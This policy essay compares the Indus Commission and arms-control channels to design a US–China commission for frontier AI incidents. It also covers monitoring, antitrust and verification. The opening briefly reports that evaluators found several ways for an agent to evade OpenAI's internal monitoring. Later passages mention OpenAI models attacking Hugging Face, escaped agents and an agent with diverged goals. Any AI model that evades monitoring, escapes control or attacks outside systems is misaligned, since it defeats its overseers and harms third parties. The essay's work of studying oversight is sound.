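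METR was working with OpenAI's permission. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had deep access for three weeks to test how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. Their report came out on 22 October, less than two weeks after the dismissals. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) when the tests began. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

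That report is some evidence for OpenAI's account, because a company determined to hide its weaknesses would not have given METR such access or let it publish the results. But a company can welcome an official evaluation and still punish an employee for commenting on it without permission. Outsiders can't judge whether the three broke the rules without seeing the policies and the messages.

The effect on other employees may matter more than who was right. Evaluators learn much from informal conversations with the people who run the systems, and an engineer who doesn't know which remarks could get them fired will say less. SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. It probably wouldn't protect a message to METR, because METR is a private organisation.

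### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The third strain began as a contract dispute. Early in 2026, the US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions, against mass surveillance of Americans and against fully autonomous weapons. The department argued that a supplier should not decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that mass surveillance would violate basic rights.

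On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

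CAISI's agreement with Anthropic seems to have survived. On 5 May, less than ten weeks after Trump's order, NIST said CAISI's new agreements built on its earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated. Those partnerships were with Anthropic and OpenAI. It would have been odd for NIST to say this if the agreement with Anthropic had ended. However, NIST did not name the models it had tested or give dates, so CAISI may have stopped testing Anthropic's models for some weeks in the spring.

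The government therefore didn't extend its quarrel to testing, or at least not for long, probably in part because it needed the information. If it had cut off CAISI, it would have known less about the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos than Anthropic's customers did. It also helped that testing a model is separate from buying it, so officials could punish Anthropic as a supplier without ending the testers' access to its models. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the White House accord beside Trump.

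This channel withstood linkage, which is mildly encouraging, but the stakes were lower than in the Indian and Russian cases. Anthropic is an American company subject to American law, and it had strong reasons to keep cooperating with the one agency that was still on good terms with it.

### Legal limits on sharing

Competition law worries the companies most. It forbids rivals from making agreements that restrain trade, and courts look at whether exchanging information helps competitors coordinate prices or output. Telling a rival about a jailbreak is usually easy to defend, since it makes both products safer without restricting supply. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. Agreeing when to release the next model is much harder to defend, because it directly limits what customers can buy.

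The dispute in 2026 is mostly about the second kind of agreement. Leading developers privately discussed creating a new safety body while their leaders publicly called for slower development, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026). They have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this request "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

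AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that the companies illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier" (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). Even a weak suit can make lawyers cautious about meetings unrelated to pacing.

Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The sceptics seem to be right that warnings about incidents don't need a broad exemption. The Frontier Model Forum has been exchanging information since 2025 under rules it designed to comply with antitrust law. Clearer official guidance would still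 help, and the Forum's director asked Congress for it in June (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) about the choice between existing law and special protection.

Sharing information can also put trade secrets at risk. The law protects a secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it, so a developer needs a confidentiality agreement before explaining to a rival how a model failed. When developers report to governments, they fear that a journalist or competitor will obtain the report through a public records request. SB 53 exempts incident reports from such requests. Meserole wanted similar clarity about information that companies volunteer to federal agencies.

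Classified information is the hardest to share. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, which testers need in order to compare a model's answers with real weapons knowledge. But an engineer without a security clearance may be unable to learn exactly what the model got right, and CAISI can't simply pass the result to another developer or to AISI. American export rules also restrict sharing, because giving certain technical information to a foreign citizen counts as an export even inside the United States. A detailed warning to Beijing would be subject to both classification and export rules, so officials would have to decide in advance how much they could say.

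### Evaluators inside the companies

Two current proposals would reduce the government's dependence on what companies choose to report. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. According to the newsletter Transformer, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

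In November, Amodei proposed something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His plan combines evaluators inside the laboratories with mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. The government could block risky training. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

A government evaluator based at OpenAI might have noticed the warning signs that the company missed before July, or at least heard about them from worried staff. The United States has kept resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since the late 1970s for similar reasons. OpenAI also couldn't fire a government employee, which would give the evaluator some protection that the three OpenAI researchers lacked. The METR exercise suggests that outsiders with deep access can find real gaps within weeks.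 But the work requires rare skills, and CAISI would struggle to hire people who have them on a budget of $10 million a year. A resident evaluator may also grow too friendly with the company, or take a job there.

The main political objection is that these rules would protect the companies already in the lead. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Large developers can spread the cost of assessments and audits over billions of dollars in revenue, which new competitors don't have. Suspicion is also reasonable when a company asks for rules it could easily meet.

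The objection is much stronger against an antitrust exemption than against resident evaluators, because an exemption would let today's leaders agree among themselves on how fast to move. A law could apply only to developers above a high threshold of computing power or revenue, as SB 53's heavier duties already do, and the government could pay the evaluators' salaries. The proposed waiting period might even hurt the leader most, since it would be the first to have a much stronger model and therefore the first to wait. A challenger close behind could use the time to catch up, unless it crossed the same threshold. Chinese developers would not have to wait, which is a problem for American policy but would do little to help American incumbents.

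## What separates the bodies that kept working from those that stopped

CAISI seems to have kept testing Anthropic's models during the company's quarrel with the US government, while the Indus Commissioners had stopped meeting well before the Pahalgam attack. The table compares these two cases with the others, but leaves out the US–China AI dialogue, which has not yet been through a crisis.

| Case | Members | Meeting duty | Data | Outside referee | Exit rule | Public visibility | Hardest test | Result |
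|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent Indus Commission | One Indian and one Pakistani Commissioner | Once a year, and on request | Monthly river data; flood warnings | Neutral Expert; Court of Arbitration | Only a new treaty | Low; reports unpublished | Litigation from 2022; Pahalgam, 2025 | In force, though India disagrees; not meeting; no data from India, by Pakistan's account; settles nothing |
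| Nuclear site lists | Indian and Pakistani diplomats | None | One list a year | None | No exit clause | Exchange announced, lists secret | Fighting of May 2025 | In force; no meetings needed; data flow; nothing to settle |
| Prisoner lists | Indian and Pakistani diplomats | None | Two lists a year | None | No exit clause | Numbers announced | Fighting of May 2025 | In force; no meetings needed; data flow; releases not settled |
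| Army hotline | Indian and Pakistani directors of military operations | None | Calls as needed | None | No known rule | Low; no record of calls | Fighting of May 2025 | Worked in May 2025 and settled when to stop firing; present use unclear |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | American and Russian navies | Once a year | Complaints about encounters | None | On notice | Low | Afghanistan; Crimea; Ukraine | In force; no known review since 2021; data unclear; settled much in the 1980s |
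| Risk Reduction Centers and launch notices | American and Russian offices | Once a year | Notices of missile launches | None | On notice | Low | Ukraine | In force; meetings unclear; notices kept in 2023, unconfirmed since February 2026; not meant to settle questions |
| Standing Consultative Commission | American and Soviet Commissioners | Twice a year | Notices of dismantled weapons | None | Six months' notice | Low; private by rule | Compliance quarrels of the 1980s | Ended in 2002; kept meeting in the 1980s; data flowed; settled little from 1981 to 1985 |
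| New START's commission | American and Russian delegations | Twice a year | Weapons data and notifications | None | Three months' notice; fixed expiry | Medium; totals published | Ukraine | Ended in 2026; no meetings after 2021; data stopped by March 2023; inspections not settled |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | American and Chinese officers | Once a year | None regular | None | Neither side has tried to leave | High when China cancels | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | In force; no meetings from 2021 to 2024, then resumed; no data; unclear what it settles |
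| CAISI's testing of Anthropic's models | A US agency and a company | None | Models and test results | None | Apparently either side can stop | Low | Trump's order of February 2026 | Apparently in force; no meetings needed; testing perhaps paused for some weeks; not meant to settle questions |

An outside referee doesn't seem to be what keeps a body working, since only the Indus Commission has one. A duty to meet doesn't guarantee that either. Four of the six bodies with such a duty have had a long gap, while India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every year without holding a meeting.

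### What the river studies found

Zawahri (2008), in *Designing river commissions to implement treaties and manage water disputes*, compared the Indus Commission with the Joint Water Committee that Israel and Jordan set up under their peace treaty. Zawahri judged the Israeli-Jordanian committee "only somewhat effective" and looked to each body's capabilities for an explanation. Zawahri argues that commissioners can do their job when they communicate directly, meet regularly, monitor the river's development and have a way to resolve conflicts. *India, Pakistan and cooperation along the Indus River system* (2009) adds that the Indus Commission's monitoring eased each country's fear that the other was cheating and confirmed that the data they exchanged were accurate.

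These studies came out soon after the Baglihar decision of 2007, when the Commission was working fairly well. It has since lost all four abilities in practice, although the treaty's text has not changed. Zawahri's list therefore describes a working commission well but is less useful for explaining what keeps one working. Regular meetings are especially hard to use as an explanation, because they are also part of what needs explaining.

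In a later study, *The Effectiveness of Joint Basin Institutions in Managing International Water Disputes*, Zawahri, Schmeier and McCracken (2025) examine more directly whether design matters, looking at joint institutions on the Euphrates-Tigris, the Mekong and the Indus. They identify data exchange, notification and conflict resolution as the features that matter, and find that different features help at different stages of a dispute. This fits the Ratle case, in which the outside bodies are still at work years after the Commissioners failed to agree. But the study is about disputes over water, and a commission also has to survive other disputes.

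The Euphrates and Tigris flow from Turkey into Syria and Iraq. IEMed's *Water Diplomacy Frameworks in the Middle East and the Euphrates-Tigris River Basin* finds that the agreements there did not require the countries to exchange data or monitor the rivers jointly, and had no clauses for droughts, which are frequent. The three countries' Joint Technical Committee exchanged data anyway, but stopped meeting in 1993.

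Gaps in the agreements may explain why this cooperation was weak, but better political relations seem the more likely reason it resumed. Climate Diplomacy's *Turkey, Syria and Iraq* reports that Syria offered to restart the committee's meetings in 1998, as relations were improving. Syria also removed a major obstacle by expelling the leader of the PKK, a Kurdish armed group fighting Turkey.

### Dead and idle organisations

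Political scientists have also studied survival statistically across many organisations. Their results apply only loosely here, because the three main studies cover only organisations with at least three member states and a secretariat or headquarters, and none of the arrangements in the table meets both criteria.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *What kills international organisations?*, traced 561 organisations that states created between 1815 and 2006 and found that 216 no longer existed. Technical bodies, such as those that set standards or share scientific research, generally survived better. Between 1914 and 1923 the death rate was 11% for technical bodies and 46% for the rest, and between 1939 and 1949 it was 16% and 38%. During the Great Depression, however, the rate was higher for technical bodies (29%) than for the others (24%), possibly because money ran out.

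Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that technical bodies last because people still need their services in a crisis and their work seldom affects the balance of power. The second reason doesn't apply to the Indus Commission, whose members are engineers but deal with how much control one country has over another's water. The International Copyright Organization is a similar case. It had 14 member states on four continents and an apparently dull subject, but it ended in 1971 amid a struggle between countries that exported books and those that imported them.

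Age usually helps as well. In 1939–49, 55% of organisations less than ten years old ended, compared with 27% of all organisations. Over the whole two centuries, the risk of ending levelled off after about 50 years. The Indus Commission was over 60 when it last met, so on age alone it should have been fairly safe.

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, sampled 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014. By the end of that period, 89 still existed, 36 had ended, 16 had successors and 9 had become part of another body. They estimated how various features changed an organisation's risk of ending in a given year, if it had lasted until then. The clearest predictor was a staff of more than 50. In the period since 1945, a staff that large went with roughly a ninth of the risk (the coefficient is −2.22, and e^−2.22 is about 0.11). Over the full two centuries, it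 went with just under a quarter of the risk (the coefficient is −1.46).

Staff can help an organisation survive by brokering compromises, finding new tasks or raising money elsewhere. During the Second World War, for example, the International Bureau of Education could not hold its annual conference, so its secretariat sent books to prisoners of war and issued postage stamps to pay for them.

But the estimate may exaggerate the effect. Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the missing numbers were for organisations that had failed. When the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff, they classed the organisation as small. An obscure body that ended long ago could therefore count as small partly because nobody had written much about it. Staff size also can't explain the differences between the cases in the table, because none of them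 has a joint secretariat.

In the study, neither a withdrawal clause nor war between members had a significant effect on an organisation's risk of death. The result on war suggests that the Indus treaty's survival through three wars was less unusual than its admirers think.

Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 economic organisations that aimed to promote free trade. Gray counted an organisation as alive only if it met at least once a year and its members traded at least as much as their size, distance and other basic features would predict. About 52% were alive and 10% were dead. The other 38% were "zombies", which stayed active while their members traded less than expected.

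Armed conflict between members was associated with zombie status but not with death, although the link weakened once Gray controlled for both the secretariat's location and its independence. This suggests that hostile governments tend to let an organisation idle instead of abolishing it. The Indus Commission was probably a zombie in 2021 and 2022, when it met on schedule but made little progress on Pakistan's objections. Debre and Dijkstra treat a body as dead only after ten years without a meeting, so by their rule even the present Commission would count as alive until 2032.

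In a later policy brief, Gray recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record. For the Indus Commission, this comparison would have given years of warning, because its meetings became less frequent and shorter long before they stopped.

### Four explanations

Shared expertise probably helps the members of a commission agree once they meet, but their governments decide whether they meet. Technical membership is the usual explanation for the Indus Commission's long life, and the best evidence for it is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which naval officers who all wanted to avoid collisions raised complaints with each other and changed how their crews behaved. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement also brings naval officers together once a year to discuss safety, but China has repeatedly cancelled its meetings.

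More expertise would not have solved this problem for the Indus Commission. In *Waters of Reconciliation*, Nahar proposes adding climate specialists to its advisers, partly on the model of a Rhine commission that drew up a joint plan for adapting to climate change. This would be useful if the Commissioners were meeting. Nahar also wants to let the Commission carry out some measures without both governments' immediate approval. That would make it harder for one side to block the Commission's work. But the two governments dropped a much stronger commission from the treaty in 1960, and India has even less reason to accept one now.

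Legal permanence has a mixed record. The Standing Consultative Commission shows the danger of an easy exit. It survived the quarrels of the 1980s but ended after the United States gave six months' notice. But the Indus treaty is about as permanent as a treaty can be, and its Commission no longer functions. Manzoor, Schnetzler and Turley (2026), in *Rivers, Resilience, and Rivalries*, argue that withdrawing would do some damage to India's reputation, since neighbours such as Bangladesh and Nepal might become wary of similar agreements with it. India evidently accepted some of that risk when it suspended the treaty.

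Permanence may be more valuable after a crisis than during one, because the parties still have a body to return to. Gray describes how the Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic organisation, met in full in 2012 for the first time in eighteen years. If both wanted to, India and Pakistan could likewise send their Commissioners back without negotiating a new treaty.

Narrow exchanges in which each side gives the same thing have a better record. The nuclear lists are the clearest example, because the two governments exchange similar documents at the same time. New START is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that symmetry helps, since Russia stopped sending data that both countries owed equally. It gives more support to narrowness, because Russia kept sending launch notices. The prisoner lists also suggest that the two sides' contributions needn't be equal, as long as each wants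 what the other has.

The bodies that kept working seem to have done so mainly because both sides still needed them. The Indian and Pakistani armies used their hotline in May 2025 because neither could arrange a ceasefire alone, and CAISI and Anthropic each had something to lose from ending the tests. India and China stopped taking part in channels they needed less than the other side did. India needs little of Pakistan's river data, and China has less use than the United States for a meeting about safety near its own coast.

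The naval reviews are the main exception. American and Russian crews have at least as much reason to avoid a collision during the war in Ukraine as they had before it, but the reviews have apparently lapsed. The explanation also risks being circular, because one can always decide after a channel fails that one side didn't need it. It is most convincing where one could have judged the need beforehand. Anyone with a map could have seen in 1960 that India would need less river data than Pakistan. It is much less clear that anyone in 2011 would have predicted that Russia needed New START's data less than the United States did.

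### Design or interest

If mutual need matters this much, design may matter very little. Governments that want to cooperate will write detailed rules, pay for staff and turn up to meetings, while those that don't will create a weak body or neglect a strong one. A researcher who finds that well-designed bodies last longer may therefore only be measuring how much their members wanted them. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this possibility but don't take a side.

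The European Commission for the Danube, founded in 1856, gives the sceptic a strong example. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes how it could collect tolls, borrow money and issue binding regulations without its members' approval. When the Austro-Prussian War left it nearly bankrupt in 1866, it used these powers to save itself by issuing bonds secured on its tolls. The same powers kept it solvent during the Great Depression.

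Control of the river mattered much more than centralisation in determining what happened to the Danube commission and the Central Commission for Navigation of the Rhine, which were both highly centralised. On 14 November 1936 Germany withdrew from the agreements behind both commissions, and in August 1940 it declared the Danube commission dissolved. When the victors of the Second World War discussed reviving it in 1948, the Soviet Union controlled the votes of all but one of the countries along the river and rejected the Western proposals. The Rhine remained under Western control, and its commission still operates.

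In Gray's statistical analysis, organisations tend to do better when their secretariats are in cities where good staff want to live. Governments can't always foresee how those cities will change. The Caribbean Community put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was relatively prosperous, to acknowledge the Guyanese prime minister's role in founding the organisation. Guyana later became one of the poorest countries in the hemisphere, and the secretariat struggled to recruit senior staff. The member states had not planned this, so the weakness can't simply reflect how much they wanted the organisation to succeed. This evidence is only partial, because it concerns how well an organisation works in ordinary times, not whether it survives a crisis.

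The general relationship between two states can't explain why one of their channels kept working while another stopped. India and Pakistan kept exchanging lists of nuclear installations while the Indus Commission stood idle. In the early 1980s, the American and Soviet navies held productive reviews while the two countries' Standing Consultative Commission was deadlocked.

However, this comparison doesn't control for the countries' interests in each subject. India wants to change the terms of the Indus treaty and has no similar complaint about the nuclear agreement. A better test would keep the countries and the subject the same and change only the channel. Two episodes come close to that.

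Russia kept sending launch notices after suspending New START. The 1988 agreement covering the notices was legally separate, so Russia could do this without appearing to retreat from the suspension. In August 2025, India sent flood warnings through diplomats. It was apparently willing to give the warnings, but not in a way that implied the treaty was still working.

Both episodes suggest that a body's design can matter when a government still has some interest in cooperating. With a separate agreement or a second route, the government can keep the useful part of a relationship while making a political point about the rest. Neither episode shows that better design would lead a government to share something it wants to withhold, such as India's monthly river data.

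Design can also change a government's interests to some extent. If two governments must hand over their lists simultaneously, each has a reason to keep sending its own, because it expects to lose the other's if it doesn't. This makes it hard to say how much the nuclear exchange has survived because of its rules and how much because each government wants to know where the other's reactors are.

The evidence for all of this is thin. The table has ten cases, and some are closely related. For example, the same diplomats handle the nuclear and prisoner lists, and most of New START's notifications went through the Risk Reduction Centers. Nine of the ten involve nuclear-armed rivals, whose fear of war may make them unusually willing to keep some channels open. The comparison of channels between India and Pakistan also relies on ones that drew attention because they survived. A fairer test would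 list every channel between the two countries in early April 2025, before India took a series of steps against Pakistan, and count how many were left a year later.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni makes the same criticism of the wider literature, in which scholars have preferred to study surviving organisations rather than defunct ones. The Indus Commission is an example, because praise for its treaty drew many writers to the case before the Commission stopped meeting. Sarfraz quotes a description of the treaty as "one of the most successful settlements" of a conflict over a shared river basin.

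New Security Beat lists several breaks in water cooperation that are seldom discussed in work on crisis diplomacy and might change the conclusions drawn from better-known cases. Egypt left the Nile Basin Initiative in 2010, Kyrgyzstan froze its membership of a fund for the Aral Sea in 2016, and Guinea briefly withdrew from the Senegal River's organisation in 2023. The United States also paused its talks with Canada over the Columbia River as trade tensions grew. The Columbia case is some evidence against the idea that mutual need keeps countries talking, because the two countries are close allies and both benefit from the river's dams and flood control.

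## What a commission for frontier AI would need

A charter for a frontier AI commission can help mainly when a government still wants to keep part of a communication channel open, as Russia still wanted launch notices in 2023. The Indus treaty is a reasonable starting point because its drafters were also writing for two governments that distrusted each other. But most of its features would need to change for AI, and some would not work at all.

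### The Indus features, one by one

The Indus commission's fixed technical posts would also suit a commission for frontier AI, but engineers alone would not be enough. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing, where the people who can test a frontier model have little power over its release and most of those with that power can't test it. The paper attributes the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks to generalists on both sides, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander describe the American team as technical. Either way, each country would need two people, one with technical expertise and one with authority. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, suggest an American office with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI, much like the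 American half of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The deputy should also take over at once if the director's post falls vacant, since CAISI lost a director after four days in April 2026.

The right to call a meeting, which the Permanent Indus Commission has, would also be useful in an AI commission if it came with a deadline. The Defense Telephone Link, an existing line between the American and Chinese militaries, needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to Elmgren and Koh. An AI commission would need to arrange a call within hours. A deadline can't force either side to respond, but it makes a refusal easy to prove, as New START's 45-day rule did.

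The joint report would need to change for AI, because it depends on a single agreed account. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments could not agree on a name for the technology. The report could set out the facts both sides accept and give each side's version of the rest. A short public notice should also record what each side delivered and when, because India's monthly river data apparently stopped without outsiders noticing.

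A scheduled exchange of data is probably the feature most worth copying, since the US–China arrangement has none. The Indus treaty requires India and Pakistan to send each other the same five sets of figures, but AI has no standard list of what to send. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) sorts what government testing institutes know into information to share by default, information to judge case by case, and information to share only with close partners. That scheme is for institutes in friendly countries. Between rivals, the default group might contain little more than testing methods, the names of contacts and counts of incidents.

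Notice of planned works is much harder to apply to AI. No American developer would describe its next model to China six months ahead, as India must describe a planned dam to Pakistan, and the description might be out of date by release anyway. Advance notice works better inside one country. An American executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, although they can decline.

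*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a stronger domestic version, in which a developer writes a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. The developer must then report, as an incident, any later event that weakens a claim in the case. The equivalent for India would be having to tell Pakistan whenever a finished dam performed differently from its design. A brief notice on the day of release, with an emergency contact, is probably the most one could expect between countries.

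The Indus dispute ladder would be too slow for frontier AI, because Pakistan first raised Ratle in 2012 and the case is still going. A commission could keep something like the Neutral Expert to establish facts within days, provided it did not judge motives. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, describes a 2015 agreement in which China and the United States agreed not to steal business secrets with the "intent" of helping their companies. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement did not last.

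A ban on unilateral exit would not transfer to an AI commission either. Few governments would bind themselves permanently on a technology that changes this fast, and permanence did not keep the Indus Commissioners meeting. Elmgren and Koh want formal recognition with provisions for renewal, but every renewal date lets a government demand something unrelated in return for renewing. A long notice period for withdrawal seems safer, with all duties continuing until it ends.

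The remaining two features, the annual meeting and inspection on request, run into problems that rivers do not have.

### How much can change between meetings

An annual meeting suited the Indus because a large dam takes years to build. AI moves faster, but how much faster depends on the measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended research problems. The models and experts chose the experiments, and the same coding agent carried them out for everyone. A model's "compute multiplier" was 2 if it needed 20 hours on an AI chip to reach a score that took the best expert 40.

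For the leading models, this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend held, it would double four times a year, so Commissioners who met every November would face models about 16 times as efficient at this kind of work as those they had discussed the year before. The Indus rules also let a reading arrive four months late, and in that time the multiplier would grow about 2.5-fold.

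The estimate of the doubling time is uncertain, with a 95% range of 1.7 to 5 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured how good each model's final result was, regardless of the computing time it used. That score has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. The table shows the growth between meetings under each assumption.

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
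|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months (fast end of the range) | 3.4× | 11.5× | 133× |
| 3.0 months (central estimate) | 2× | 4× | 16× |
| 5.0 months (slow end of the range) | 1.5× | 2.3× | 5.3× |
| 14.6 months (final results) | 1.2× | 1.3× | 1.8× |

An annual meeting looks almost adequate by the measure in the last row. There are also reasons for caution about the sixteenfold figure, which extends a trend that had lasted less than a year and comes from tasks run on a single chip with quick, clear scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier for the two models they tested fell by roughly half. Neither measure tracks danger directly, because a model that designs experiments well isn't necessarily better at breaking into a bank.

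Still, meetings cost little, and holding them quarterly would limit the change between sessions to about a doubling on the central estimate. The events of 2026 also support frequent meetings, without relying on any benchmark. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, and a commission that met only in November would not have discussed the attack until four months later.

A commission that meets four times a year needs an agenda that produces results. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial talks to rate twelve possible topics for US–China discussion. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts. But repairing shared software would suit a commission because it would give engineers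 on both sides regular work that helps both countries.

### Secrets, companies and the missing gauge

Pakistan can check some of India's river data because the water flows past Pakistan's own gauges. China has no comparable way to measure what happens inside OpenAI. The nearest physical equivalents to the water are the chips and electricity that AI uses, and researchers have worked out in some detail how governments might monitor them.

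*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with an agreement. Three rely on hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that record things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start on those three fairly soon, although a whistleblower programme may find little if only a few loyal employees know about a violation. The hardware methods can probably be evaded until researchers solve several technical problems.

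All six are aimed at computing on a very large scale, meaning thousands of chips running for months, which is what a treaty limiting training would need to check. A commission that exchanges warnings has a different problem, because an escaped agent may use too little power for any meter to detect. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspection of data centres can often stand in for missing technology. They may be right about limits on training, but an inspector would not see a near miss that happened a month earlier, and the United States and China are unlikely to admit each other's inspectors soon. Inspection on request is therefore the feature of the Indus commission that most clearly fails to transfer to AI.

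When an AI agent breaks into an outside company, that company's own logs may be the best substitute for a downstream gauge, because the commission can compare them with the developer's account. If several notices matched the victims' logs, each side would have more reason to believe the notices it couldn't check. Near misses inside a laboratory leave no outside logs, so for those the commission would depend on whistleblowers and resident evaluators.

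Secrecy is also a bigger obstacle for frontier AI than for the Indus. A flow reading is just as useful to India after Pakistan has seen it, but an intelligence agency can no longer exploit a software flaw once the other side repairs it. A full description of how a model failed can also help attackers before anyone has fixed the problem. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends removing names and combining incidents so that companies can report without exposing their models. That works less well in a small group, where rivals can often guess who had the accident.

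Another way is to share a defence without revealing the secret behind it. The US Energy Department's nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since 2024. According to the Asia Society, they and Anthropic developed software that recognises dangerous nuclear questions, and other developers are learning the method through the Frontier Model Forum. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that rivals could similarly develop common ways to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, without revealing the weights.

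Companies enter the field, merge and fall behind, so the membership rule has to keep working without new negotiations. A relative threshold, such as coming within a tenth of the leading score on agreed tests, would move with the frontier, while a fixed threshold of computing power would soon go out of date. Whoever buys a developer should inherit its duties. A developer that falls behind should keep reporting for a while, because people will still be using its older models.

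### Three possible memberships

A commission of two governments is the easiest to set up. Elmgren and Koh favour this form because the United States and China lead in frontier AI and each extra party brings its own agenda. Their channel would be voluntary, limited to technical facts, and used regularly outside emergencies. But an official who relays a developer's message may be unable to answer the first follow-up question. A bilateral body also leaves out countries that an incident may reach first, as one reached Australia in June 2026.

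Adding developers to the commission would bring in the people who understand the systems. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a coordinating group with subgroups that include industry representatives. The subgroups would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for notices and review incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren use the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement as a model, which is slightly worrying because China has often cancelled meetings held under it. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see value in them. The maritime record supports their claim about value much better than their claim about regular meetings.

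Company representatives would also bring commercial interests. They could lobby against a rival or learn more about its problems than competition law allows. It would be safer for each developer to report to its own government's office and send an engineer to speak only when the commission discusses that developer's incident. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a different mix of governments and companies in a US-led partnership with allies. Its members could share more with each other, but the partnership would not give them a way to warn Beijing.

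The third possibility is a body of developers with a neutral secretariat. *AI Security Priorities* suggests an information sharing and analysis centre, of the kind that banks and power companies already use to exchange security warnings. Members might pay fees and receive different levels of access. A quarrel between governments would not automatically stop such a body. But it could not oblige anyone to report, and American export rules would make it hard to admit Chinese companies on equal terms. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns against making defenders depend on one firm's voluntary disclosure, and recommends reporting rules, secure channels and liability protection for developers that disclose information.

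A mixed commission seems best. The two governments would hold the posts, because only they can order a response. Developers would report through the governments, and a small secretariat would keep the records. Such a commission would cost more than a telephone line and take longer to negotiate, so the governments could sensibly begin with the line and add the rest later.

### What should trigger a call

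The trigger must not depend on proof of harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested eight criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for international coordination, two qualified for an alert, and three were discarded. The paper found that rules requiring confirmed harm miss cases in which a developer can see the danger but not its result. For example, if someone steals a model, the developer knows about the theft but may never learn what the thief did with it.

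Gomez and colleagues borrow from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox. For AI, the incidents that must always be reported would include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and a developer losing control of its model. They also group small incidents that share a cause, as European rules for financial firms do. A hundred minor break-ins by the same faulty agent would count as one large incident.

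A list still leaves room for disagreement. One of the ten cases involved an autonomous agent whose goals had diverged from its developer's, and even that led only to an alert. Two governments could easily classify such a case differently. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* suggests that rivals could start by agreeing on what counts as an AI incident. The Commissioners could then test that definition on past cases at each meeting.

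Speed is also a problem. Under the 2025 proposal for an incident regime, developers would have to tell their government immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering an incident. A day may be too long to wait if an agent has escaped, but developers often need that long to work out what happened, so they should be allowed to call early with little more than a suspicion.

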